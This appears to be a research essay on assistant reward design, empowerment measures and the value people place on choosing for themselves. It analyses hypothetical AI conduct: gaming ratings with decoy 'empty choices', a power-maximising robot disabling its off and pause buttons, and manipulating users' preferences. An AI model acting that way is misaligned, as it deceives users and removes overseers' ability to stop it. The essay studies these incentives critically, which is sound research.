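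Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the same general reward for a robot that helps to stack blocks into one of two shapes. The hidden goal is again only the shape, but their result bears on control. Suppose the robot interprets each block as if the human were working alone, and her best move towards the shape she wants would also suit the other shape. If the robot initially gives the right shape probability $b$, her move can raise that probability to at most $2b/(1 + b)$. Starting from 0.25, it reaches only 0.4, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever she does. A robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal avoids this, because somebody who wanted the other shape would have placed the block elsewhere. She can then get the shape she wants, whatever the robot believed at first. This protects the instrumental value of choosing, but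 a robot that had guessed the right shape from the start would have no reason to wait for her.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes learning from comparisons as a special case of the assistance game in which the human acts only to inform the assistant about the reward. This helps explain why both approaches so easily leave out $d$. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can influence what happens next, instead of inferring a hidden reward.

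### Rewards that count more than the result

Since 2025, several groups have trained assistants on rewards that cover how a task gets done as well as whether it gets done. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds three scores together. The first is for completing the task. The second subtracts 0.1 for a question that the simulated user thinks about but can't answer and 0.5 for one that would take real work to answer, and adds 0.05 if every question was easy. The third reflects whether the assistant followed the user's preferences about the interaction, such as asking nothing or asking only at the start.

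When Sun and colleagues rewarded only task success, the score on a programming task rose from 38.6 to 56.8, but the score for following the user's preferences fell from 69.1 to 57.4. With all three rewards, the preference score rose to 89.3 and the task score was 56.3, so respecting the user's wishes barely reduced task success. The assistant also did better on eight preferences that were not in its training. In a test with 33 people who could program, it scored 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the model it started from, although the two solved nearly the same share of problems.

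This is the closest any of these systems comes to a personal $d$. But the preferences are about how much the assistant asks and in what form, and none gives the user authority over a particular decision. A preference such as "let me pick the database myself" would do that, and the same training method could probably handle it.

Other rewards treat a person's involvement only as a burden. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, begin with the objective $R - wU$, where $R$ is task performance, $U$ is the number of times the assistant involves the user, including to check an answer, and $w$ is the penalty for each involvement. Raising $w$ spared the user effort but worsened the results, because the assistant gathered less information. They therefore set $w$ to zero and instead penalised the assistant for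 turning to the user twice in a row and for failing a task before using all its allowed turns. Their method improved results and reduced user effort, but neither reward allows for a user who would like to be asked.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a broader reward for assistants that can stay silent, ask, help or act. The reward is the sum of the benefit to the task and a long-term benefit that the user endorses, minus penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. One could count $d$ as part of the long-term benefit, though the framework has no separate term for it.

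| Reward | Counted besides the result | What it implies about the person deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, office supplies | Nothing | No value |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, Minecraft | Nothing | No value |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, variant | Only the assistant's blocks earn points | A loss |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, blocks | Nothing | No value |
| Sun and colleagues | Effort of questions, personal preferences | A cost, with room for a personal value |
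| Yao and colleagues | Repeated requests to the user, failures that end early | A cost |
| *Proactive Service Agents* | Several costs, a long-term benefit | Left open |

Rewarding an assistant for getting users the right thing can still work against their wish to take their time. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 19 models as assistants to simulated travellers, scoring them on whether they record the right choice and whether they meet the traveller's needs. Models that scored higher on choices tended to score lower on needs, with a rank correlation of −0.63. Most of this negative correlation came from a single need, which often required the assistant to hold off on the choice. Without that need, the correlation was −0.27 and no longer statistically significant. Waiting lowered the choice score because an open choice scores nothing, not because the eventual choices were worse. Training on that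 score as a reward would therefore favour assistants that hurry people into a decision.

### Empty choices

A developer who finds $d$ too hard to estimate might ask people to rate how much in control they felt and reward the assistant for high ratings. The assistant could then earn reward by making people feel in control without giving them control. Suppose the reward is the value of the result, minus the effort, plus twice the traveller's rating on a ten-point scale. As in the earlier example, the assistant's plan is worth 78 to her and her own is worth 70. The assistant can book its plan without asking, let her choose freely, or show her its plan beside two hotels that it knows she will reject.

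| What the assistant does | Result | Effort | Feeling of control | Reward | True value to her if $d$ is 14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Books its plan unasked | 78 | 0 | 2 | 82 | 78 |
| Lets her choose freely | 70 | 2 | 9 | 86 | 82 |
| Shows its plan and two bad hotels | 78 | 1 | 8 | 93 | 77 |

The empty choice earns the highest reward but is worth the least to her, because she goes to the trouble of choosing and still doesn't decide. A free choice would earn more only if it felt better by more than 4.5 points out of ten, enough to make up for the outcome gap of 8 and the extra effort of 1. That difference has to be larger the better the assistant gets at planning holidays, so its incentive to offer empty choices grows with its skill. These figures are invented, and the argument is a prediction from incentives, not a report of what a trained assistant has done. It assumes only that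 people can mistake an arranged choice for a free one and that the assistant can learn when they do.

The first assumption is plausible. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that someone can have the final say on whether to use an AI's output without controlling the action the AI carries out. *Proactive Service Agents* warns against automatically maximising trust, engagement or acceptance, and the same reasoning applies to a reported feeling of control.

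A developer can't just distrust a person's sense of agency whenever it exceeds the control she is exercising at that moment. The users Yang and colleagues studied largely kept their sense of agency with a robot they had programmed themselves. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compares people who pressed a button for an AI's help with people who received it automatically. It suggests that well-timed automatic help may preserve a sense of autonomy if it follows the user's own settings. In both cases the person had decided earlier how the system would act, so the feeling has some basis.

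The developer could instead reward the assistant for the choices it records people making, which is the $d \cdot c$ of the original formula. But if a click on any list counts as deciding, the assistant earns the full $d$ even when the list contains only the two bad hotels. It could also divide one decision into many, asking about the pillow, the floor and the colour of the luggage tag, and collect $d$ each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook example of the same fault, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt keeps dumping it out and cleaning it up again. Making $d$ smaller for trivial matters would remove most of the gain from such questions. It would also fit the results of the Zurich experiment, in which people gave up about twice as much for control when the stakes doubled.

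Giving choice a smaller value in trivial matters wouldn't stop the assistant from padding a list with bad hotels, because the hotels on that list differ a great deal. To detect padding, the developer could have the assistant occasionally show the traveller the full range of hotels, at random, and see what she picks. If she often picks a hotel that the short list would have left out, the assistant has been making the decision by choosing the list, and it should earn no reward for letting her pick from it.

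## Rewarding an assistant for what the person can still bring about

If an assistant shows the traveller its own plan beside two bad hotels, she can choose between them but has hardly any influence over where she stays. Some researchers want to reward assistants directly for giving people that influence, which they call *empowerment*. An assistant can increase her empowerment without knowing which holiday she wants, just as a host can unlock every door in a house without knowing where a guest is going. If influence were what people valued about choosing, developers who rewarded empowerment would also not need to estimate $d$, the intrinsic value of choosing, for each person and kind of decision.

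### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment builds on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A gambling game in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) provides an example. Players picked a room with two slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. In some rooms, each machine gave its own colour 70 per cent of the time and a third, shared colour otherwise. So 70 per cent of the time, someone who saw only the token could tell which machine the player had used, and the rest of the time they learned nothing. If the player used both machines equally often, the mutual information between the player's choice and the token was 0.7 bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In other rooms the two machines had identical odds, so the token revealed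 nothing about the player's choice and the mutual information was zero.

In general, for actions $A$ and a later state of the world $S$,

$$I(A; S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $H(S)$, the *entropy* of $S$, is how uncertain an observer is about the later state, and $H(S \mid A)$ is how uncertain the observer remains after learning what the person did. Neri and Rommeswinkel measure freedom with the same quantity, but use a person's preferences in place of her actions.

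The 24 students who played the game preferred rooms where the machines differed, even when both kinds of room paid the same on average. When the rooms with identical machines paid more (2.30 dollars on average against 1.95), the students showed no significant preference either way. This suggests people will give up something for influence, but the money was imaginary. The experimenters also sometimes changed the tokens' values after a player had committed to a room, and only a player with two different machines could then switch to the better one. The students may therefore have valued influence instrumentally, as a way to earn more if the values changed.

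In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment as the largest mutual information a person could achieve from her present situation $s$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \ldots, a_n)} I(A_1, \ldots, A_n;\ S_n \mid s).$$

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over her next $n$ actions. Without it, a commuter who takes the same train every day would have no empowerment, although she could go anywhere on the network. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach. Tickets to four different cities give her 2 bits, while four tickets to Lisbon give her none. The padded list of three hotels scores about 1.6 bits, as much as a list of three good ones, because hotels she would refuse still count.

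### Helping without guessing the goal

A robot that infers where someone is going can get it wrong. In an example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that she wants B and opens only that one. A robot that increased her empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because she is too big for it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. Du and colleagues also use empowerment to distinguish assisting people from acting in their place. If heavy objects blocked a corridor, their robot would clear a path for the person rather than carry her.

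Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation in which blocks surrounded a person on a grid and a robot could move them. When the robot inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the correct goal was missing from the robot's list, she reached it in only 55 per cent of trials, because the robot sometimes put a block on top of it. When the robot instead acted to increase her empowerment, she always reached the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average. They conclude that inferring the goal works better when there are few possible goals and the robot knows them all, and that empowerment is safer otherwise. In another study, real people steered a simulated lunar lander. Computing empowerment there would have been too slow, so the researchers rewarded the assistant for the variety of states the lander could end up in. The assistant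 learned to keep the lander stable, and people landed it more often.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024), replaces the maximum with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later. This is easier to estimate because the assistant can learn it by watching her. It also correctly gives the padded list a score of zero, because she always picks the same hotel.

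Myers and colleagues also proved the first formal link between empowerment and how well people do by their own standards. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be effective empowerment added up over time, and let $J$ be the average reward a person receives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the actions that serve her goals and $e$ is about 2.72. If $\beta$ is also 2.72, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5.

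The theorem requires four assumptions:

- Her rewards could follow any pattern across the possible states of the world, and every pattern is equally likely.
- She could eventually reach any state from any other.
- She is more likely to take an action the more reward it brings, according to a standard formula.
- The assistant looks far enough into the future.

The equal-likelihood assumption is the least realistic, because it makes a traveller as likely to want a week in the airport as a week on the beach. $J$ is an average over all these imaginary travellers, so a real one could have high empowerment and still do badly. The theorem also gives only a minimum for this average, so raising $\mathcal{E}$ raises the reward an assistant can guarantee but might not change the actual average.

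The assumption about the distant future also weakens the link to influence, because in the proof the effect of any single action fades over a long enough time. Her action still carries information about the far future, but only because her goal shapes both. The rewards in the theorem also depend only on the state of the world, so unless that state records who made a decision, the theorem covers outcome satisfaction but not $d$.

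Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a simulated cook in a video game. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 39 with an assistant that inferred a reward and 69 with one that moved at random. Their assistant also scored highest in the other two kitchens, but they did not test it with people.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Coding assistants often begin a long block of code well and then make a wrong assumption about what the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues used effective empowerment to train an assistant, Empower, that stops writing before it makes such an assumption.

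They started with 4,138 programming problems and one attempted solution to each, written by a language model in place of a person. They cut each solution at a random point and used another language model, which was not given the problem, to estimate how likely the text after the cut was. Each added word or symbol makes the whole passage less likely, so they kept the longest passage whose probability stayed above a threshold. They then trained the assistant to write that passage and stop.

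Suppose a programmer has just typed the start of a loop, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she will complete the line in the usual way. If she does, there is a 5 per cent chance that she will then write one particular instruction inside the loop, so the line and the instruction together have a probability of 4.5 per cent. An assistant that writes only text with a probability above 80 per cent would complete the line and leave the instruction to her.

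This relates to empowerment because the mutual information between what she types next and the rest of the program cannot exceed the entropy of what she types next. If her next line is easy to predict, typing it herself gives her little influence over the program, so she loses little when the assistant types it. But the name she gives a variable may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does, so the method makes the assistant stop at arbitrary details as well as at real decisions.

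Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a language model again standing in for the programmer. The model accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added some code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants. Some of those assistants were trained to write passages of fixed or random length, and some had no extra training.

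| Simulated programmer | Assistant's base model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | Qwen, 8 billion | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 8 billion | 21.8% | 19.8% |
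| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best every time, beating the best alternative by 10 to 151 per cent. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over one trained alternative, but the detailed results show an improvement that large for only one pair of models.

Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people write a short program with Empower and with an untrained assistant limited to 20 words or symbols at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Participants also deleted less of the text they had accepted from Empower.

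With so few participants, the true share who prefer Empower could be from about 52 to 94 per cent. Participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less often and gave them less to read, regardless of where its suggestions ended. A fairer test would compare it with an assistant whose suggestions are equally short and infrequent but end at random points. Neither assistant made decisions for the programmer, who had to press a key to accept each suggestion. The study shows that people like an assistant that writes the obvious code and then stops, but it doesn't measure how much they value making the remaining decisions.

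### Counting the goals a person can reach

Mutual information treats all differences between results alike. An app that offered the traveller 1,024 colours of luggage tag would give her 10 bits of empowerment, while an app that let her choose between Lisbon and Norway would give her only one bit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer the first kind of app even when the second would let the person achieve every goal she might have.

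An outcome can also carry full information about a person's choice without being what she wanted. Suppose someone rewired the second app so that the Lisbon button booked Norway and the Norway button booked Lisbon. An observer could still tell from each booking which button the traveller had pressed and where she wanted to go, but she would end up in the wrong country whenever she trusted the labels.

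Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid both problems by counting goals. For each goal $g$ that a person might have, they ask how likely she would be to achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Calling this chance $C_g$, they define her power as

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. The suggested value is 2. If she can achieve either of two goals with certainty, her power is $\log_2(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$ bit. If she can instead choose only between two coin tosses, one leading to goal 1 or goal 2 and the other to goal 3 or goal 4, she can achieve each goal with a probability of one half, so her power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits. Klyubin's measure gives one bit in both cases, because even with the coin tosses she can choose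 which pair of goals is possible.

Their main argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry. Someone who can pick any of $k$ results for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If chance determines which of the $k$ results occurs, whatever she does, then all the power lies with chance, and they think her score should be as far below zero as it was above zero in the first case. Only an exponent of 2 makes this true. The convention is reasonable, but it isn't based on evidence about how much people mind uncertainty.

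The measure also allows for human error. Suppose the traveller wants one particular hotel on a list and is about a seventh as likely to click each wrong hotel as the right one. The table compares the two measures for lists of different lengths.

| Hotels on the list | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Klyubin's empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
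| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 2% | 8.6 | −2.9 |

Klyubin's measure always gives a longer list a higher score. Heitzig and Potham's peaks at about six hotels, and a list of 400 scores worse than no choice at all. An assistant that maximised their measure would have a reason to avoid choice overload, but it might not offer a list that suits her. She picks the wrong hotel from the six 40 per cent of the time, and many people would rather choose from two and usually get the right one.

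Heitzig and Potham derive several other behaviours from their objective. If people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and mind delay only slightly, the robot asks for confirmation once before acting. It also commits in advance to how it will respond to an order, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

Some of the incentives are less welcome. If people achieve more with the robot than without it, the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, since destroying it would permanently lower their power. It also disables a pause button if people are likely to press it and would lose a lot while the robot was paused. An objective meant to protect people's power would thus take some decisions away from them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, adds that the AI might manipulate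 people's beliefs. It suggests that such effects may not be undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power overall. Someone who thinks people have a right to switch off their own robot would reject that defence, because it relies on the measure of power they dispute.

Researchers cannot treat empowerment and power as interchangeable even in simple cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them, along with a third measure, how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goal, in randomly generated environments that excluded both the irrelevant options and the crossed wires. The measures were correlated, but they agreed on which situation was best only about half the time. The mathematics doesn't settle which kind of influence people should have, so a developer has to decide.

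### Other people's influence

An assistant that gives its user more options can also leave other people with fewer. For example, a manager's assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms in case the manager needs them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this *bystander disempowerment*. An assistant disempowers a bystander if her effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant acting at random.

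They generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and boxes that could block either of them. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. They also varied the assistants' abilities, from pushing a neighbouring box to moving any box on the grid and freezing the bystander for three turns. The table shows how often each assistant reduced the bystander's influence.

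| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The headline range of 27 to 96 per cent comes from the two assistants with the most abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, which it could remove by freezing her. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's options, so it had less reason to freeze her.

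The figures near the middle of the range are harder to interpret because any fall in the bystander's influence counts as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that raised or lowered her influence by chance would score about 50 per cent, and only the 96 per cent figure is far above that. The definition also compares the trained assistant with one that acts at random. In one grid, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowering her because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, although an assistant that did nothing would have left her just as stuck.

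Increasing the user's empowerment doesn't protect bystanders either. In another 110 grids, where people first had to collect a key, the assistant that increased the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106. Training it on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. Heitzig and Potham propose giving extra weight to whoever has the least power. With one setting of their formula, taking away a person's last bit of power outweighs any gain to seven others who started with one bit each. But the formula gives the assistant's owner no special priority, so buyers may not want an assistant trained on it.

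### Influence and the act of choosing

Suppose the assistant books the week in Lisbon without asking, but with free cancellation. The traveller can still go to Norway by pressing one button, so her empowerment is about the same as before, but she hasn't chosen anything. If deciding for herself is worth 5 points to her, she has lost those 5 points, and no measure of what she can still bring about will show the loss.

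Effective empowerment gives an even clearer answer in the original example, where the assistant predicts her choice perfectly. Her choice then has no entropy, so by this measure making it gives her no influence, and the assistant takes nothing from her by booking. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to assistants that take an action automatically whenever the person would predictably take it. That makes sense for closing brackets but less sense for choosing a holiday, because the better an assistant knows someone, the fewer decisions it would leave to them.

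The lottery experiments by Freundt, Herz and Kopp also suggest that people value more than influence. Participants who gave up their choice had no influence over which lottery they got, whether a stranger or a coin decided. Empowerment measures how much control a person loses, regardless of who or what takes over, so it was the same in both cases. Yet participants paid about twice as much to keep the choice from a stranger as to keep it from a coin.

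The gambling game can separate influence from the act of choosing. In a second experiment, Mistry and Liljeholm included rooms in which a computer alternated between the two machines while the player watched. *Substance use and the value of control* describes a later version that varies both who picks the machine and how much the machines differ. Someone who cares only about influence should be indifferent to who picks when both machines have the same odds, so a player who still wants to pick in that case values the act itself.

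Empowerment differs most from the intrinsic value of choosing when that value is negative. More than a quarter of the participants in the lottery experiment would pay to hand over the choice, and an assistant maximising their empowerment would give it back to them. It would also try to keep the decision about the father's operation with his daughter, who wants the surgeon to make it, because on Heitzig and Potham's measure she has one bit of power if she can choose either operation and none if the surgeon chooses. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday once they have a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one for that reason.

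Letting goals include how a result comes about could repair part of this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals that concern a whole sequence of events, such as eating an apple after finishing a coffee. "Pick the hotel myself" and "have the surgeon decide" could be goals of the same kind if the assistant's model of the world records who decided. This would bring in Sen's comprehensive outcomes. But if every goal counts equally, the assistant would only make sure that the daughter could either decide or delegate, without knowing which she wanted. Heitzig and Potham mention that goals could be weighted by what the assistant learns about a person. With enough weight on goals about who decides, their measure would begin to behave like a reward that includes $d$, and the developer would again have to estimate how much the daughter cares who decides.

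In practice, though, empowerment and a positive $d$ often give an assistant reason to behave the same way. Under either, it has reason to ask before buying a ticket the traveller can't return, and to offer several real alternatives instead of one plan and two decoys. It also has reason to leave her the decisions it cannot predict, at least when they make a difference to her. If she tells it to book any direct flight under 200 euros, it can satisfy both objectives by following that rule and letting her cancel it at any time.

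## Why training on outcome satisfaction could crowd out choice

An assistant that developers train only on outcome satisfaction gains nothing from letting the traveller make a choice that it could guess. The worry is that such assistants cause *crowding out*, a lasting fall in the decisions people make for themselves because an assistant makes them. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. The training signal omits who decided.
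2. The people who rate the assistant do not mark it down for deciding.
3. The assistant can influence who decides.
4. People do not readily take decisions back.

### What each premise does

Suppose the traveller's own holiday plan is worth 73 points to her and the assistant's is worth 78. Choosing takes 2 points of effort, and her $d$, the intrinsic value of choosing, is 14. She would be 7 points better off deciding for herself. Because the assistant's score includes the 5-point gap in outcomes but not the 14 points from choosing, it still books its own plan if all four premises hold, and she lets it do the same for her next holiday.

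This shows only that she will make fewer decisions. Whether she is worse off depends on her $d$, and someone who would pay to avoid choosing may be glad to make fewer.

The first premise is roughly true of common training methods, although some newer rewards also count how an assistant treats its user. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), developers typically train on preferences collected in single interactions. A rater of one conversation might notice that the assistant booked a hotel without asking, but couldn't see that it had booked every hotel since March. If developers added an accurate estimate of $d$ to the reward, the assistant would leave this holiday to her.

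An annoyed user can give a lower rating even without such a term, so the argument needs the second premise. But she has to take off more than 7 points to change what the assistant does. If she takes off 6, which is less than half of what the choice was worth to her, the assistant keeps booking. She may also not notice what she has lost. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an analysis of real conversations, according to which the AI made 11 to 26 per cent of the contributions that shaped the user's goal, and users overestimate their own share.

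The third premise is true of an agent that can buy tickets, but not of a search engine that only ranks them. Where the premise is false, the assistant has no opportunity to take over, but people might still hand over their decisions unprompted because they like the results.

Without the fourth premise, the traveller would cancel the booking, tell the assistant to ask next time and lose 7 points only once, which wouldn't amount to crowding out. This premise looks like the weakest of the four, since telling a program to stop is easy. The main reason to believe the premise is that people may get worse at a kind of decision when they stop making it.

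### Eight holidays later

Suppose she loses some practice each time she hands over a holiday, so that her next plan would be 1 point worse. An assistant that counts $d$ leaves the first holiday to her. She stays in practice, the gap stays at 5, and each holiday is worth 73 + 14 − 2 = 85 points to her. If the assistant ignores $d$, it books every holiday, and each is worth 78 points to her.

| Holidays already handed over | Value of her own plan | Outcome gap | Gap plus effort | Her gain from deciding the next one |
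|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 73 | 5 | 7 | +7 |
| 4 | 69 | 9 | 11 | +3 |
| 7 | 66 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| 8 | 65 | 13 | 15 | −1 |

After eight holidays, the developers realise their mistake and add $d$ to the objective. The corrected assistant finds that the next holiday would be worth 77 points to her if she decided and 78 if it did, so it keeps deciding. She still gets 7 points less per holiday than if she had never stopped choosing. Her ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the holidays are as good as ever. A developer who compared the assistant's plans with hers would see that its lead had grown from 5 points to 13, and might take this as a sign that it had become more useful.

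However, the corrected assistant does not look far enough ahead. If she regains a point of skill with each holiday she plans, taking back the decision leaves her 1 point worse off the first time, no worse off the second, 1 point better off the third and 2 points better off the fourth. She is ahead overall by the fourth holiday, or by the sixth if she relearns at half that speed. An assistant that looked several holidays ahead would return the decision to her, unless she could not regain her skill.

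*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports a model by Caosun and Aral in which using AI leaves a worker worse off over a lifetime than having no AI. This happens when whoever decides how much AI to use has a shorter time horizon than the worker, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker personally. An assistant's objective that leaves out $d$ is similar to the second case.

The figures for the holidays are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much skill she loses. If the loss stopped at 6 points, gap plus effort would never exceed 13, and an assistant that counted $d$ would hand the decision back immediately. How much skill people lose is also uncertain. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) warns that surveys linking heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish a decline. But the gap can widen without any loss of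 practice if the assistant improves.

### Handing over decisions without being pushed

People can fall into the same trap with an assistant that never takes a decision uninvited. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who faces many similar tasks and delegates a share $q$ of them to an AI. Her skill $h$ and the AI's skill $m$ both lie between 0 and 1. Doing tasks herself raises her skill and delegating lets it decay, so her skill changes at the rate

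$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1-h)\left[(1-h)(1-q) - \Delta\, h q\right],$$

where $\Delta$ sets the strength of the decay. She delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than hers and less whenever it is worse:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \kappa\, q(1-q)(m-h)(2-m-h).$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how quickly she adjusts.

If she always delegates the same share of her tasks, her skill settles at a single level. With $\Delta$ at 2 and 30 per cent of tasks delegated, her skill ends up at about 0.54, wherever it started. But if she adjusts her reliance to the results, she can end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation. Small differences at the start can decide which. For example, if she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, she becomes dependent if she initially delegates more than a third of her tasks and independent if she delegates less. A better AI lowers that threshold, to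 a ninth or lower when the AI's skill is 0.8, so she becomes dependent from a wider range of starting points.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI does better with it at first, but eventually does worse than if she had never used it. They assume that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfect skill and so overtakes the AI, which is doubtful for a growing number of tasks. Where the AI stays better than even well-practised people, depending on it need not make the results worse. People would still lose the value of choosing for themselves, which the model leaves out. They intend the model to show qualitative patterns and have not calibrated it to human behaviour.

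One remedy they study is to add a penalty $\lambda$ to delegating when a person compares the AI's work with her own. For an AI with a skill of 0.5, a penalty of 0.11 has the same effect on her reliance as lowering the AI's skill to 0.4. A person who valued making her own choices and took that into account would add such a penalty herself.

### Faithful to intentions that change

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can do what people intend and still leave them with less control over their lives. They define agency as the ability to select future goals that serve one's well-being. People judge an AI by their intentions, but using the AI also shapes those intentions. People can still feel in control after losing it, so they may not notice the loss. An AI that has learned human values will know that people value agency, but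 only as one value among many, and over time it will give up their agency for things that are easier to provide. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to evaluate agency separately from reward, with a possibly infinite penalty for actions that remove or weaken a person's future goals.

A simulation illustrates the argument. A human-like agent repeatedly picks one of four actions, which all bring the same reward in the long run but whose values drift at random. An AI works out the best action and raises its value by 1/200 as much as the random fluctuations. Over 10,000 steps, the agent comes to choose a single action more and more often. Such a small push can matter because random changes partly cancel out. If they are independent, 10,000 random changes typically add up to about 100 times the size of one change, while 10,000 pushes in favour of the same action add up to 50 times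 the size of one random change. The results were similar when the AI knew only the agent's original values.

The simulation shows how weak, steady influence can narrow what someone chooses. It doesn't show that AI systems faithful to human intent must have this effect, because the researchers built in the AI's influence on values and gave the agent no lasting reason to prefer variety. The agent also still picks every action itself, and it earns far more reward than it would without the AI. A traveller who returns to Lisbon every year because she has come to love it may not have lost anything by narrowing her choices.

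The 2023 summary says the loss of agency is guaranteed. But *Position* (2024), the version published at a machine-learning conference, says more cautiously that preserving agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

A commenter on the summary objected that people value having several good options, so an AI that learned human values would preserve them. This in effect denies the first premise. The author replied that human values are flexible, so learning them gives limited protection against an AI that changes them. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on how humanity could lose influence in small steps, similarly doubted that this loss would happen if developers could easily align each AI system with its designers' intentions. Such alignment would protect the traveller's choice only if the designers intended to count its value.

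### When the wish to choose changes

The traveller's $d$ may fall as she gets used to having her holidays booked. Suppose it drops by 1 with each holiday she hands over, while the gap widens by 1. After four holidays, her $d$ is 10 and gap plus effort is 11. An assistant that counts her current $d$ would therefore keep choosing for her after four holidays, half as many as before, and by then she might well agree with it.

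*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He hates the material at first, so the AI loses 100 points, but once he is converted it gains 100 points each time it shows him more. An AI that adds up how Bob feels at each moment will convert him if it plans for more than two steps. An AI that served only Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one.

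Developers could add $d$ to the assistant's score when the traveller decides or subtract $d$ when the assistant does. Both versions lead to the same behaviour if $d$ never changes, but they create opposite incentives if the assistant can influence her preferences and so change $d$. Under the bonus, the assistant gains by making her enjoy choosing more, perhaps by praising her taste in hotels. Under the penalty, it scores 71 points while she insists on choosing, but 78 if it can persuade her not to care and then book its own plan. Her ratings could work like the penalty if she marks the assistant down for deciding, so an assistant that plans far enough ahead might learn to soothe her annoyance instead of asking first.

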